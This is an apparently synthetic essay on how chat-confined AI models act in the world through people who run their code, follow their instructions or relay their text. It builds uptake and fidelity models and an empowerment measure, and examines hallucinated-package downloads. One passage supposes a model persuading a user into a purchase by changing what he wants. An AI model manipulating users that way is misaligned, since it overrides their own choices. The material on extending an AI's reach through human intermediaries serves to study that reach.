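# Human intermediaries as actuators for text-only AI systems

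## How a model that only writes text comes to act through people

A chat-confined model is an AI model whose only output is text, including code, on a user's screen. It has no tools, accounts or machines of its own. It still affects things outside the chat because people run its code, carry out its instructions and pass its words on. How much it can affect therefore depends on how often people act on its text and how closely they follow it.

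The arrangement is older than chatbots. In one clear example, AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. The program ran on Google's servers and could not move stones itself, so Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones on the points it chose.

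In engineering, an actuator is the part of a system that turns a signal into a change in the world, such as the motor in a robot arm. In Seoul, the actuator was Huang. A person in his position is a human intermediary, someone whose action turns a model's output into an effect. How well this works can be described in terms of uptake and fidelity. Uptake occurs when a person acts on an output, and the uptake rate is the share of outputs that people act on. Fidelity is how closely a person's actions match the instructions in the output.

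Huang's uptake and fidelity were both close to total, for reasons that seldom hold elsewhere. His job was to play AlphaGo's move, whatever he thought of it, and a Go move names one of 361 points on a grid, so nobody can follow it only in part. One commentator quoted by Google thought AlphaGo's move 48 in the fifth game looked like a mistake, but Huang played it anyway. He carried out AlphaGo's moves just as faithfully in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, so faithful execution doesn't guarantee good output. A chatbot user is less constrained than Huang. She can ignore the answer, act on half of it, or misread it, and instructions for bleeding a radiator leave much more room for error than a point on a grid.

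### From text to effect

A chatbot only outputs text, but that text has effects when someone uses it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, defines a chatbot as a statistical model "trained to generate a text response given some text input". People often say that a chatbot "only outputs text", usually to suggest that it cannot do much, but that description leaves out what people do with the text. A prescription is only text too, and its effects depend on a pharmacist and a patient.

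A model's text can have an effect by three routes. The sample prompts that Chatterji and colleagues wrote for the software that sorted their data happen to include an everyday example of each.

- **Code that the user runs.** A user asks for a Dockerfile, a short file from which a computer builds and packages an application. She saves the answer and runs it, and the computer does what the file specifies, whether or not she has read every line.
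- **Instructions that the user follows.** A user asks "does ice reduce pimples?", reads that it can help with the swelling, and holds an ice cube to his chin.
- **Text that the user passes on.** An employee asks the model to rewrite a complaint to the human resources department and sends the new version. Passing model text to a third party, word for word or after editing, is called relay.

The model's text takes effect differently depending on how the user acts on it. If the user runs code, the computer executes it as written, including any errors. A person following instructions fills the gaps with their own knowledge and may leave out a step. A relayed complaint has no effect until another person reads it and decides what to do, and that person may not know that a model was involved.

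The older name for this setting is oracle AI, meaning a system that only answers questions. Writers on AI safety used the term long before chatbots became common, mostly when debating whether limiting a system to answers would keep its effects small. A tool-using agent, by contrast, runs the code or sends the email itself, although software agents now also hire people for physical tasks.

### Where help ends and persuasion begins

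Not every act that follows from a model's text belongs to these routes. One user asks for a script that deletes duplicate photographs and runs it. She already wanted the duplicates gone, and the model supplied the means. Another user asks why his phone is slow, and over twenty messages the model talks him into wanting a new one, which he buys. The text led to this act too, but by changing what he wanted.

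The phone purchase is a case of deliberate persuasion, in which a model selects output to change what a person wants or believes. Persuasion is a separate subject with its own experiments, and the photograph case does not require it. In the three routes, people act on the model's output because they asked for help.

The line depends on what the output was for, not on whether anyone's beliefs changed. Another of the sample prompts in Chatterji and colleagues' study, for example, asks what to look for when choosing a health plan, and the person who types that question wants her beliefs to change.

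Real cases can involve both help and persuasion. Suppose a user asks for a workout plan and gets a sensible one that ends by recommending a protein powder he had never thought about. He does the exercises and buys the powder. In doing the exercises, he is simply using the help he asked for. Whether the powder counts as persuasion depends on why the model included the recommendation, which often can't be determined from the transcript alone.

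### The user moves first

In the typical exchange that Chatterji and colleagues describe, the user sends a message and ChatGPT replies. A model confined to chat cannot start an exchange, so it cannot raise a matter with someone who could act on it unless that person writes to it first. Once a user asks a question, the model's useful replies are mostly those the user will accept as an answer. A reply about tax law to a question about pimples, for example, would probably puzzle the user. The model can add a suggestion or ask a question in return, but the user still has to take it up.

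So users' questions limit what a model confined to chat can affect. AlphaGo is again the extreme case, since the only question it answered during the match was where to place the next stone.

Some requests limit the model much more tightly than others. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how its model Claude is used, Anthropic (2026) rated conversations from 1 to 5 by how much of the decision-making the user left to Claude. Calculations, translations and simple questions scored lowest, because the request largely determines the result. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored high, because the user names a goal and leaves many choices open. Someone who asks for a website has decided its topic and purpose, but probably not how it stores passwords. Users' requests therefore limit where a model can have effects more than they limit what those effects are.

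Users also keep steering after the opening request. In Anthropic's data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt.

### What people ask for

If questions limit where a chat-confined model can act, a record of what people ask shows roughly where it can. The newest large record is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October 2026. It covers ChatGPT's consumer plans and draws on a million messages a month from users who give their age as 18 or over. A language model sorts each message by topic, and no person reads it. Most of the shares below come from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), which draws on these files. The figures for seeking information come from Search Engine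 Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), and the last row is the remainder.

| Topic of the message | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Everything else | 7.6% | 16.9% |

These topics do not match the three routes exactly. Instructions fit best under practical guidance, but that topic also includes tutoring and brainstorming, which may lead to nothing beyond the user's learning something. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample, which ran from May 2024 to June 2025, tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of all messages and general how-to advice 8.5%. Practical guidance also includes health, fitness and self-care advice, while recipes fall under seeking information. The share of messages that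 ask for something to carry out is therefore probably above 8.5% and well below the 28.1% for practical guidance as a whole.

Writing requests are the main source of text that users pass on to other people. About two thirds of the writing requests in the 2025 study asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise rework text that the user had supplied. Much of the content then comes from the user, and the model contributes wording, selection and tone. This limits what the model can convey to other people through the user, though leaving an awkward paragraph out of a summary can still matter a good deal. Users also keep some of the writing in their own files and never send it to anyone.

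The figures are most misleading for code, which they show as a small and shrinking route. The 4.6% includes maths and data analysis, so the share for programming alone is even smaller. But the dataset leaves out all business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the earlier decline may reflect programmers' move to other tools, including agents that write code on their own. If so, people still use model-written code but now get some of it from systems in which nobody has to copy the text across and run it, and that code falls outside the chat-confined setting.

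A topic's share of messages can fall while the number of messages about it rises. According to Chatterji and colleagues, daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans grew nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, so a topic could have lost half its share over that year and still almost tripled in volume.

Anthropic's June report sorts conversations by what they produced, which comes closer to the three routes. About a third of Claude conversations produced conversational outputs such as explanations and guidance, another third produced written deliverables such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth produced code and technical work. Code is far more prominent here than in the ChatGPT data, even though the count leaves out Claude Code. The figures do not describe a model confined to chat, because they combine ordinary chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude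 carries out as an agent. Claude's users are also not typical, since people in computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of both its usage and its survey respondents, compared with 4% of employment in the United States.

More than 80% of the Claude conversations that produced guidance or recipes were for personal use. This matters for the instruction route because usually no colleague or supervisor sees advice before someone follows it at home.

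Chatterji and colleagues also labelled each message "asking" if the user sought information or advice, "doing" if the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and "expressing" if the user wanted neither. Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Doing made up about 56% of work-related messages. The pattern has held since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported in August that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, and that asking remains the largest category outside work. Meanwhile, the work-related share of consumer messages fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, by Rijo's count.

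The study's examples suggest that requests labeled "asking" can lead to action, as can those labeled "doing." A user who asks how to recover from a sports injury is asking, and one who requests a recovery and training plan to print out is doing, but both may spend the next month on the same exercises. The plan is easier to follow closely because it is already a list of steps. The labels differ in the form of the output, which affects how closely users follow the advice at least as much as whether they act on it.

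All these shares depend on whose conversations the researchers had. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper from the 2025 study with the same main title, examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found a mix of topics close to OpenAI's global one. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found a quite different mix, with writing at 33% and practical guidance at only 15%. Its conversations come from WildChat, a public collection from a third-party chatbot whose users agreed to share what they typed and may well differ from other users. OpenAI's own figures also differ. Search Engine Journal pointed out that the 2025 study put seeking information at 24% of use by mid-2025, whereas the Signals data give 18.3% for June of that year, with the same sorting instructions and no published explanation. Differences of five or six points between sources are therefore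 weak evidence of any change in behaviour.

A more basic limitation is that these figures count only requests. OpenAI's software labeled what a user wanted by looking at the message and up to ten earlier ones in the same conversation, so the data don't show whether the employee ever sent the complaint to human resources.

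## Measuring an action space that runs through people

The same complaint can stay in a drafts folder or reach the human resources department, so counting the texts a model can write doesn't measure what it can bring about. The number of possible texts is enormous but easy to calculate. Their effects depend on what people do with them, so any measure of those effects has to include probabilities.

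### Counting texts

The nominal action space of a chat-confined model is the set of all texts that it could output. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the reply has n, there are V options for the first token, V for the second and so on, which gives Vⁿ possible texts. Numbers this large are easier to handle in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one text out of Vⁿ takes

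n × log₂(V) bits.

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000^1,000 possible replies of 1,000 tokens, or about 17,600 bits (log base 2). The number of replies has 5,302 digits. Allowing shorter replies adds almost nothing, because there are 200,000 times as many texts of 1,000 tokens as of 999. Any agent that acts in sequence faces the same growth. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions.

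This figure is an upper bound, since nearly all of those texts are gibberish. Each letter in English is highly predictable from the ones before it, so English carries only about 1 bit of information per character, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1951. If a token averages four characters, a 1,000-token reply in ordinary English carries about 4,000 bits, less than a quarter of the bound. The number is smaller still when the reply has to answer a user's question, because most English texts of that length would not answer it.

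Even an exact count of sensible replies would be a poor measure of their effects. "Turn the valve anticlockwise" and "turn the valve to the left" are different texts with the same result. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together may need only a yes or a no, which is one bit, but that bit can matter more than a long essay. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) raised this problem for agents in general, where many actions lead to the same result and the same action can lead to different results.

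### From text to outcome

Suppose a tenant asks how to bleed a radiator. Before the radiator can warm up, she has to read the reply, decide to act on it and understand it. She also needs a radiator key, and perhaps her landlord's permission, and then she has to do the job correctly. The probability of an outcome o, given a text t, is the product of these stages:

P(o | t) = P(reads) × P(decides | reads) × P(understands | reads, decides) × P(has means and permission | all of these) × P(executes correctly | all of these)

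The vertical bar means "given". Strictly, the product needs one more factor, the probability that the instructions work when someone follows them correctly. AlphaGo's instructions failed in the fourth game even though the person placing its stones followed them correctly. Setting this factor to 1 isolates the human part of the chain.

Each probability applies only to the people who got through the earlier stages. Suppose half of all users understand a reply and half decide to act on it. If they are the same people, half get through both stages, but multiplying the two overall shares would give a quarter. Studies usually measure different stages on different groups, so multiplying their figures can give a result that is far too high or far too low.

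A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. If an employee doesn't have administrator rights on her laptop, clearer instructions make her more likely to understand how to install a program, but she still can't install it.

The effective action space can now have a definition. It contains every outcome for which at least one text reaches a stated probability p:

E(p) = { o : max over t of P(o | t) ≥ p }

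The maximum picks the best text for each outcome, so the definition measures what a model's text could achieve and does not measure which text a given model would write. Two restrictions keep the definition consistent with the three routes. First, the texts must be replies to something the user asked for, because otherwise the best text for some outcomes would be one that persuaded her to want them. Second, P is specific to a user and her request, so the model has a different effective action space for a plumber than for a tenant who types the same question.

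The size of the space can be interpreted only if the threshold p is given. Lowering p can add outcomes to the space but not remove them. A threshold of 0.5 is suitable for measuring what a model can usually get done. For a dangerous outcome, 0.01 may be better, particularly when a great many people receive similar answers.

### Five steps, twenty steps and a script

Two numbers are enough for a rough calculation. Let uptake, here the chance that the user reads the reply and decides to act, be 0.75. Let fidelity be 0.9 per step, which covers understanding the step, being able to do it and doing it correctly. If every step has to succeed, an instruction with k steps works with probability

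0.75 × 0.9ᵏ

A 5-step instruction then succeeds with probability 0.44, and a 20-step one with probability 0.09. Both inputs are illustrative. The 0.75 borrows the share of participants who reported following GPT-4o's personal advice in a trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, while the 0.9 is simply a round number. The result is very sensitive to that second input:

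| Steps | Fidelity 0.90 per step | Fidelity 0.95 per step | Fidelity 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

No entry exceeds 0.75, because a user who ignores the reply completes no steps. Uptake is the main limit for short instructions, and fidelity is the main limit for long ones. With p at 0.5, the longest instruction that qualifies has 3 steps for a user who makes one slip in ten steps (a fidelity of 0.9) and 40 steps for a user who makes one in a hundred (0.99).

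The formula assumes that any error ruins the result and that errors are independent. Real tasks are often more forgiving. A tenant who forgets to put a towel under the radiator wets the floor but still gets a warm room. Some people also make more errors than others. Suppose half of all users never make a mistake and the other half get each step right with probability 0.8. Average fidelity is still 0.9, but the 20-step instruction now succeeds with probability 0.38 instead of 0.09, with nearly all the successes coming from the careful half. Using the average fidelity of a mixed population therefore underestimates how often long instructions succeed. The example also allows only one attempt, and a user who can go back and ask what went wrong is more likely to succeed.

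A script changes the calculation more than any of this, because the user makes one decision and the machine then executes every line. With an uptake of 0.75, a script of 20 lines and one of 2,000 each run with probability 0.75, or 0.68 if copying and pasting counts as a step with fidelity 0.9. A longer script may still be more likely to fail, since it gives the model more places to make a mistake. The machine executes those mistakes too, whereas a person carrying out the steps by hand may well stop at an instruction that looks wrong.

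### Empowerment

The threshold definition is tailored to this setting. A more general measure of what an agent can bring about has existed since 2005, when Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment. They wanted a single measure of control that would suit any agent, and their examples ranged from a bacterium in a sugar solution to a person with money in the bank. Their idea was to treat the path from an agent's actions to its later sensations as a communication channel, much like a telephone line. What the agent does is the message sent, what its sensor registers some steps later is the message received, and the world in between is the line. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

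empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and p(a) is the probability with which the agent picks each sequence. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two, the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂[ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

The sum runs over all actions and readings, and p(s) is the probability of a reading, averaged over the actions. A panel with four buttons, each of which reliably lights a different lamp, gives its user 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons light the same lamp, the user still has four actions but 0 bits of empowerment. The measure thus avoids the problem that Klyubin and colleagues saw in counting actions, and it would treat the two descriptions of a turn of the valve as one.

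Empowerment measures potential. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment*, a later introduction that shares the 2005 paper's main title, with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. Similarly, a channel's capacity depends on what an agent could do if it chose its actions freely. A model confined to chat never has that freedom, because the user picks the subject.

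**A person in the channel adds noise.** A user who replaces the panel can receive any of four instructions. If she carries out the one she gets with probability 0.75 and otherwise does nothing, the capacity falls from 2 bits to 1.5. If she always acts, but in a quarter of cases carries out one of the other three instructions at random, the capacity falls to about 0.79 bits. Imperfect fidelity therefore reduces capacity more than imperfect uptake here, although she carries out the right instruction equally often in both cases. Doing nothing produces no false result, whereas a wrong action looks exactly like the right response to a different instruction.

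*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found another form of the same effect in simulations with several agents. An agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it cannot accurately predict. Agents that maximised their empowerment avoided collisions for that reason alone. A chat-confined model cannot avoid an unpredictable user, because she is its only route to anything outside the chat.

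**Knowing the user helps.** Say half of all users have Windows and half have a Mac, and a command for one fails on the other. A model that doesn't know the user's machine can offer a single command that works for half of them. If the user mentions her machine, the model can give a command that works every time. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes context-free empowerment, which averages over the states of the world before finding the best mix of actions, from context-dependent empowerment, which finds the best mix in each state and then averages. A model confined to chat gets much of its context from the user's own words, so a detailed question lets its answer do more.

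**The model may never receive feedback on the result.** Klyubin and colleagues count only influence that the agent can perceive. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, he won't know he has this control, and it doesn't count. By that rule, a model whose user bleeds the radiator and then closes the chat has no empowerment over the radiator, even though the advice worked. Later researchers have often dropped this requirement. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the channel from actions to future states, regardless of who observes them, and lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. In a chat, this dependence corresponds to a closed loop, in which the user reports back and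 the model adjusts its next output. The paper's agent is a human who shares an environment with a robot, and the calculation averages out the robot's behaviour, treating the robot as part of the environment. For a chat-confined model, the roles are swapped, so the model is the agent and the user's habits become part of the channel.

Empowerment and the threshold definition can disagree. If each of 1,024 different 20-step procedures succeeds with probability 0.09 and otherwise changes nothing, the capacity is 0.09 × 10, or about 0.9 bits, nearly as much as a perfectly reliable choice between two outcomes. But with p at 0.1, the effective action space contains none of these procedures. The measures disagree because capacity describes what an agent can achieve over many uses of a channel, as *Goal Revelation* also points out. Most people who ask how to fix a radiator want it fixed once, so the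 threshold is more informative for a single request.

Researchers have begun to estimate empowerment for language models that act on their own. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this with simple games played through text. In one, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes. Its empowerment was very low when immovable boxes confined it to two squares, higher when there was an open route between the boxes, and higher still when it could push the boxes. GPT-4o-mini played all three versions, so the differences came from the surroundings and what the agent could do in them.

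Two choices that Song and colleagues made would carry over to a chat. They measured influence under the actions a model actually takes, instead of its maximum. They also compared texts by meaning, using numerical representations in which "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" lie close together. Simple counting treats those as two separate states and goes wrong when the wording varies. In the two games used as a check, their estimates tracked directly calculated values well, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Those games carry out every legal move exactly, which can't be assumed in a chat because a tenant doesn't carry out every instruction exactly.

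### Ten bits a second

A person in the channel is slow as well as noisy. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how much information human behaviour carries and arrives at roughly 10 bits a second. Its main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second, and at 1 bit per character, it is 10 bits a second. The figure per character is much lower than the logarithm of the number of keys because English is predictable. The typist relies on that predictability, and typing speed drops sharply when the text is a random string of characters.

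Other tasks give similar figures. A competitor who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in 11.8 bits a second. Memorising binary digits gives about 5, and top-tier Tetris about 7. Reading is higher, at 28 to 45 bits a second. Zheng and Meister describe many of their figures as rough estimates, probably accurate to within a factor of two.

At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 29 minutes to act out 17,600 bits by hand, for instance by retyping a 1,000-token reply in which every token was as unpredictable as the upper bound assumes. Allowing for the factor of two, the time could be anywhere from 15 minutes to an hour. A user can paste 1,000 tokens of code into a terminal in a single action.

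The difference comes mostly from the route the information takes, not from her speed. In the pasted case, the information goes from the chat window to the computer through the clipboard, and the user supplies only the decision whether to run the code, which is at most one bit. Forwarding a text unchanged works the same way. The human rate therefore limits instructions, and anything a user retypes or rephrases, far more than it limits code or word-for-word relay. Pasting also makes checking the slow part, since a reply of 4,000 characters takes between one and a half and two and a half minutes to read at the speeds above, and the user can paste it without reading it.

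The most obvious limitation of this comparison is that it uses the upper bound. At 1 bit per character, the same 1,000 tokens of ordinary English contain 4,000 bits, equivalent to just under seven minutes of expert typing. That is still far longer than one gesture, but much shorter than half an hour.

The number of bits in a text is also a poor guide to how much activity follows from it. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an essay on brain–computer interfaces, points out that a skilled Rubik's cube solver makes only a few high-level decisions a second, while trained fingers, touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the rest. Similarly, a few words can call on a large store of knowledge that speaker and listener share. A plumber can turn the 19 characters of "Bleed the radiators" into an hour's work, but a beginner needs the full set of steps. How much information a reply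 must carry therefore depends on how much the user already knows, and a person's low information rate does not by itself keep effects small.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the 10-bit estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Following written instructions is mostly a conscious task, at least for a beginner, so his objection matters less here than it would for a claim about the whole nervous system.

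Even for one activity, the information rate depends on which differences count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites two estimates for speech, about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister decide which differences count by fixing a task, so in typing they count a different key but not a slightly harder keystroke. Adjusting a radiator requires less precision than typing a manuscript. The tenant has to turn the valve the right way, but most other variation in their movements doesn't affect the result. Much of the time it takes to carry out real instructions, such as time spent waiting for glue to dry, also has nothing to do with information.

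### What would have happened anyway

So far the calculation credits the model with everything that follows its text. The tenant might have found a video and bled the radiator without any chatbot. Only the part that would not have happened anyway counts as the model's effect:

effect of t on o = P(o | t) − P(o | baseline)

The baseline is what would happen without the model's text. In the illustrative example, suppose people would complete the 5-step job with probability 0.35 without the model, because instructions for it are widely available, and the 20-step job with probability 0.01. The model's effects are then 0.44 − 0.35 = 0.09 and 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. These are nearly equal, even though people using the model complete the 5-step job almost five times as often as the 20-step job. Ranking outcomes by how often people achieve them with a chatbot's help can therefore give a very different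 order from ranking them by how much the chatbot contributes.

The same correction applies to the effective action space. As defined above, it includes outcomes that are likely whatever the model writes, such as the tenant going to bed that night. We can exclude them by requiring the effect, not just the probability, to reach a threshold. Outcomes that a text prevents should also count, since effects can be negative. For example, a user who asks whether she can mix two cleaning products, and learns that the mixture gives off a toxic gas, is less likely to be poisoned.

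Empowerment compares p(s | a), the probability of a result given one action, with a baseline p(s), the probability averaged over all the actions, so a result that is equally likely after every action adds nothing. For a text-only model, this compares the effect of one text with the effects of its other texts, but someone deciding whether to release the model usually wants to know what people would do without it.

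The measured effect of a chatbot's instructions depends on what other help people would have without them. Instructions for a common repair have a large effect compared with no help at all and a smaller one compared with a search engine. Compared with a rival chatbot that gives much the same answer, the effect may be close to zero. The right baseline depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know what its own release adds can compare it with the rival chatbot, but a regulator considering a rule for all chatbots would learn little from that comparison, since the rule would change the rival's answers too.

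How the outcome is described matters just as much. If the tenant would otherwise have called a plumber, the model didn't affect whether the room got warm, but it did affect who did the work, when, and what it cost. Klyubin and colleagues met the same difficulty with a reader who can turn the page of a book with either hand. The two actions have the same result if only the page counts, but different results if the feel of the hand counts too. A coarse description such as "the heating works" hides some effects, while a very fine one makes every reply look consequential because some detail always changes.

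A transcript cannot show what effect a reply had, because it contains only the reply the user received. Even if she truthfully says "I did it and it worked," we do not know what she would have done otherwise. Estimating that takes a comparison group, ideally a randomly assigned one. The comparison can change the conclusion substantially. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, most participants reported following the chatbot's advice, but two to three weeks later their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies.

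## Code that users run

In a trial of personal advice, researchers mostly have to rely on participants' own reports of what they did. Code can leave a more reliable record, because when a program downloads something from a public server, the download is counted there. Researchers have used these counts to find out whether people run commands that a model made up.

### From the chat window to the machine

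Suppose an analyst wants to summarise a folder of reports. She describes the task in a chat and gets thirty lines of Python and a command to run first that installs extra software. She copies both. She may read them, or only look for the folder name she has to change, before she runs them.

Once a user runs a script written by a text-only AI system, the machine follows the text exactly, and the script has all her permissions. It can read, change or delete any file that she can, and use passwords and access keys saved in her account. The operating system treats pasted lines just like lines she wrote herself.

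The script can also bring in code that nobody in the chat wrote. Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers share through public registries. The largest registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A command such as "pip install" followed by a package's name downloads that package and any others it needs, and installing a package can itself run code inside it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry and that neither reviews first-time uploads. The effect of an install command therefore depends on code that a stranger published and the user may never look at.

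Code can also keep running after the chat ends. If the analyst schedules her script for every Monday, it produces a summary each week, without another decision from her, until somebody turns it off. For these reasons, a single decision to use the AI's output usually has more effect when the output is code than when it is written instructions.

### A package that did not exist

Models sometimes name packages that do not exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli". Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, has a command-line tool of that name, but the tool comes in a package with a different name. Anyone who ran the install command the models gave got an error.

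Those errors leave no public trace. Nesbitt points out in an essay on package names that a registry's logs of failed requests could show which missing packages people try to install, but would be just as useful to an attacker. Lanyado instead published an empty package under the missing name and tracked its downloads. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reported in March 2024 that the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, or about 330 a day.

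This is a natural experiment on uptake, since the people who ran the command did not know anyone was counting. However, the download count needs a baseline, because mirrors copy whole registries and security scanners fetch new uploads to inspect them. Lanyado therefore published a second package called "blabladsa123", a name nobody would install on purpose, to see how many downloads came from scanners. This control is sensible, but he gives no count for it and does not explain whether the 30,000 downloads he calls "authentic" are what remained after subtracting it.

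Other estimates of the background traffic on PyPI are old and differ widely. In a 2013 mailing-list exchange, krekel's *Inflated download counts*, Donald Stufft put it at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 downloads for most new packages, and krekel doubted that mirrors were the cause. Subtracting that leaves at least 27,000 of Lanyado's downloads. In *pypi download counts seem unrealistic*, a question-and-answer thread from about the same time, one maintainer counted 14,335 downloads of a package but only 146 after removing the obvious bots. If the same 1% applied to Lanyado's package, about 300 downloads would remain.

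The higher figure seems the better guide to how many downloads were not background traffic. Mirrors and scanners fetch a package each time its owner releases a version, so their traffic grows with the number of versions and has little to do with how many people want the package. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes an npm package that passed 50,000 downloads in three days because its owners had published hundreds of versions. An empty placeholder needs only one version, so it would probably get far less of this traffic.

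Even so, 27,000 downloads would not mean 27,000 people. Many software teams use servers that rebuild and test a project whenever someone changes it, and each rebuild may install every package again. A contributor to *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a discussion among Python developers, describes a project whose rebuilds might cause hundreds of downloads a day. One or two projects like that could account for Lanyado's whole daily average. Other factors lower the count. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* notes that the installer reduces downloads by keeping local copies of packages. One download to a company's internal mirror can also serve a whole office.

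The number of people is therefore unknown and could be anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands. But someone had to add the command to each of those projects, so there was some uptake.

### Was it the model's doing?

It is also unclear how many of those people got the command from a model. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and lists generated code, bad advice on forums and users' own mistakes as possible causes. User error is quite plausible here, because someone who knows that the tool is called huggingface-cli might well guess that the package has the same name.

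Lanyado also found the command outside the chats, in the installation instructions of a research repository from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. One of Hugging Face's own projects also called the package. Both companies have since removed these references. People who followed Alibaba's instructions may never have asked a chatbot anything, and nobody has established whether a model supplied the command. Durnas writes in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba copied a hallucinated command, but Lanyado reports only that the command was in the instructions.

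A later project shows how many downloads wrong package names can attract, although nobody attributed these names to AI. In *npx Confusion* (2026), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes searching documentation and scripts for commands that use npx, a tool that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. He claimed 128 package names that those commands used but nobody had ever published. Over seven months, the packages drew 121,539 downloads. He estimates that mirrors and scanners add 60 to 100 downloads per release, so if each package had one release, they would account for only about 7,700 to 12,800 of the total. The downloads also dipped over the Christmas holidays, which suggests that they followed people's working patterns even where a server did the downloading.

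Three names made up 79% of the total. The largest, openapi-generator-cli, is a mistake similar to huggingface-cli, because the real package has a longer name. It had 3,994 downloads in the last week of Eriksen's count, while Lanyado's package averaged about 2,300 a week. An ordinary documentation error can evidently produce as much traffic as Lanyado saw, although models may have written some of that documentation too. A large part of Lanyado's count could have occurred without any model.

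The experiment cannot provide an uptake rate, because only the companies that run the models could count how many times the models recommended the package.

A second invented name drew far less traffic. In October 2025 someone added 47 model-written "skills" (instruction files for AI agents) to a public repository. At least two of them told the agent to run "react-codeshift", apparently a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By the time Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories, nearly all of them copies of the original. Yet *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) reports only about 74 downloads on the first day, which it attributes to mirrors and scanners, and one to four a day after that.

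He infers that agents made the later requests, though a download count doesn't show whether an agent or a person made the request. Either way, twelve downloads in five days is very few for a command with 237 copies. Most people who copied the repository probably never needed that file, whereas many programmers want huggingface-cli. How often people run a command seems to depend much more on how many of them need the result than on how widely the text has spread.

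### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security 2025. They gave 16 models questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 were not in the registries, and these included 205,474 distinct names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models 21.7%. These figures are lower bounds because an invented name counted as real if someone had already registered it.

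Only 7% of the outputs contained an explicit install command. For the rest, the researchers asked the same model which packages its code needed, or which would suit the task. They wanted to imitate a user who runs the code, gets an error and asks what to install. Many of the invented names would therefore have reached a user only if she had asked a follow-up question.

Lanyado's tests had given much higher rates, 24.2% for GPT-4 and 22.2% for GPT-3.5, against 4.05% and 5.76% in the larger study. Part of the gap may arise because his figures seem to count questions that produced an invented package name, while Spracklen and colleagues counted the names themselves, and one answer can name several packages. He also covered five programming languages.

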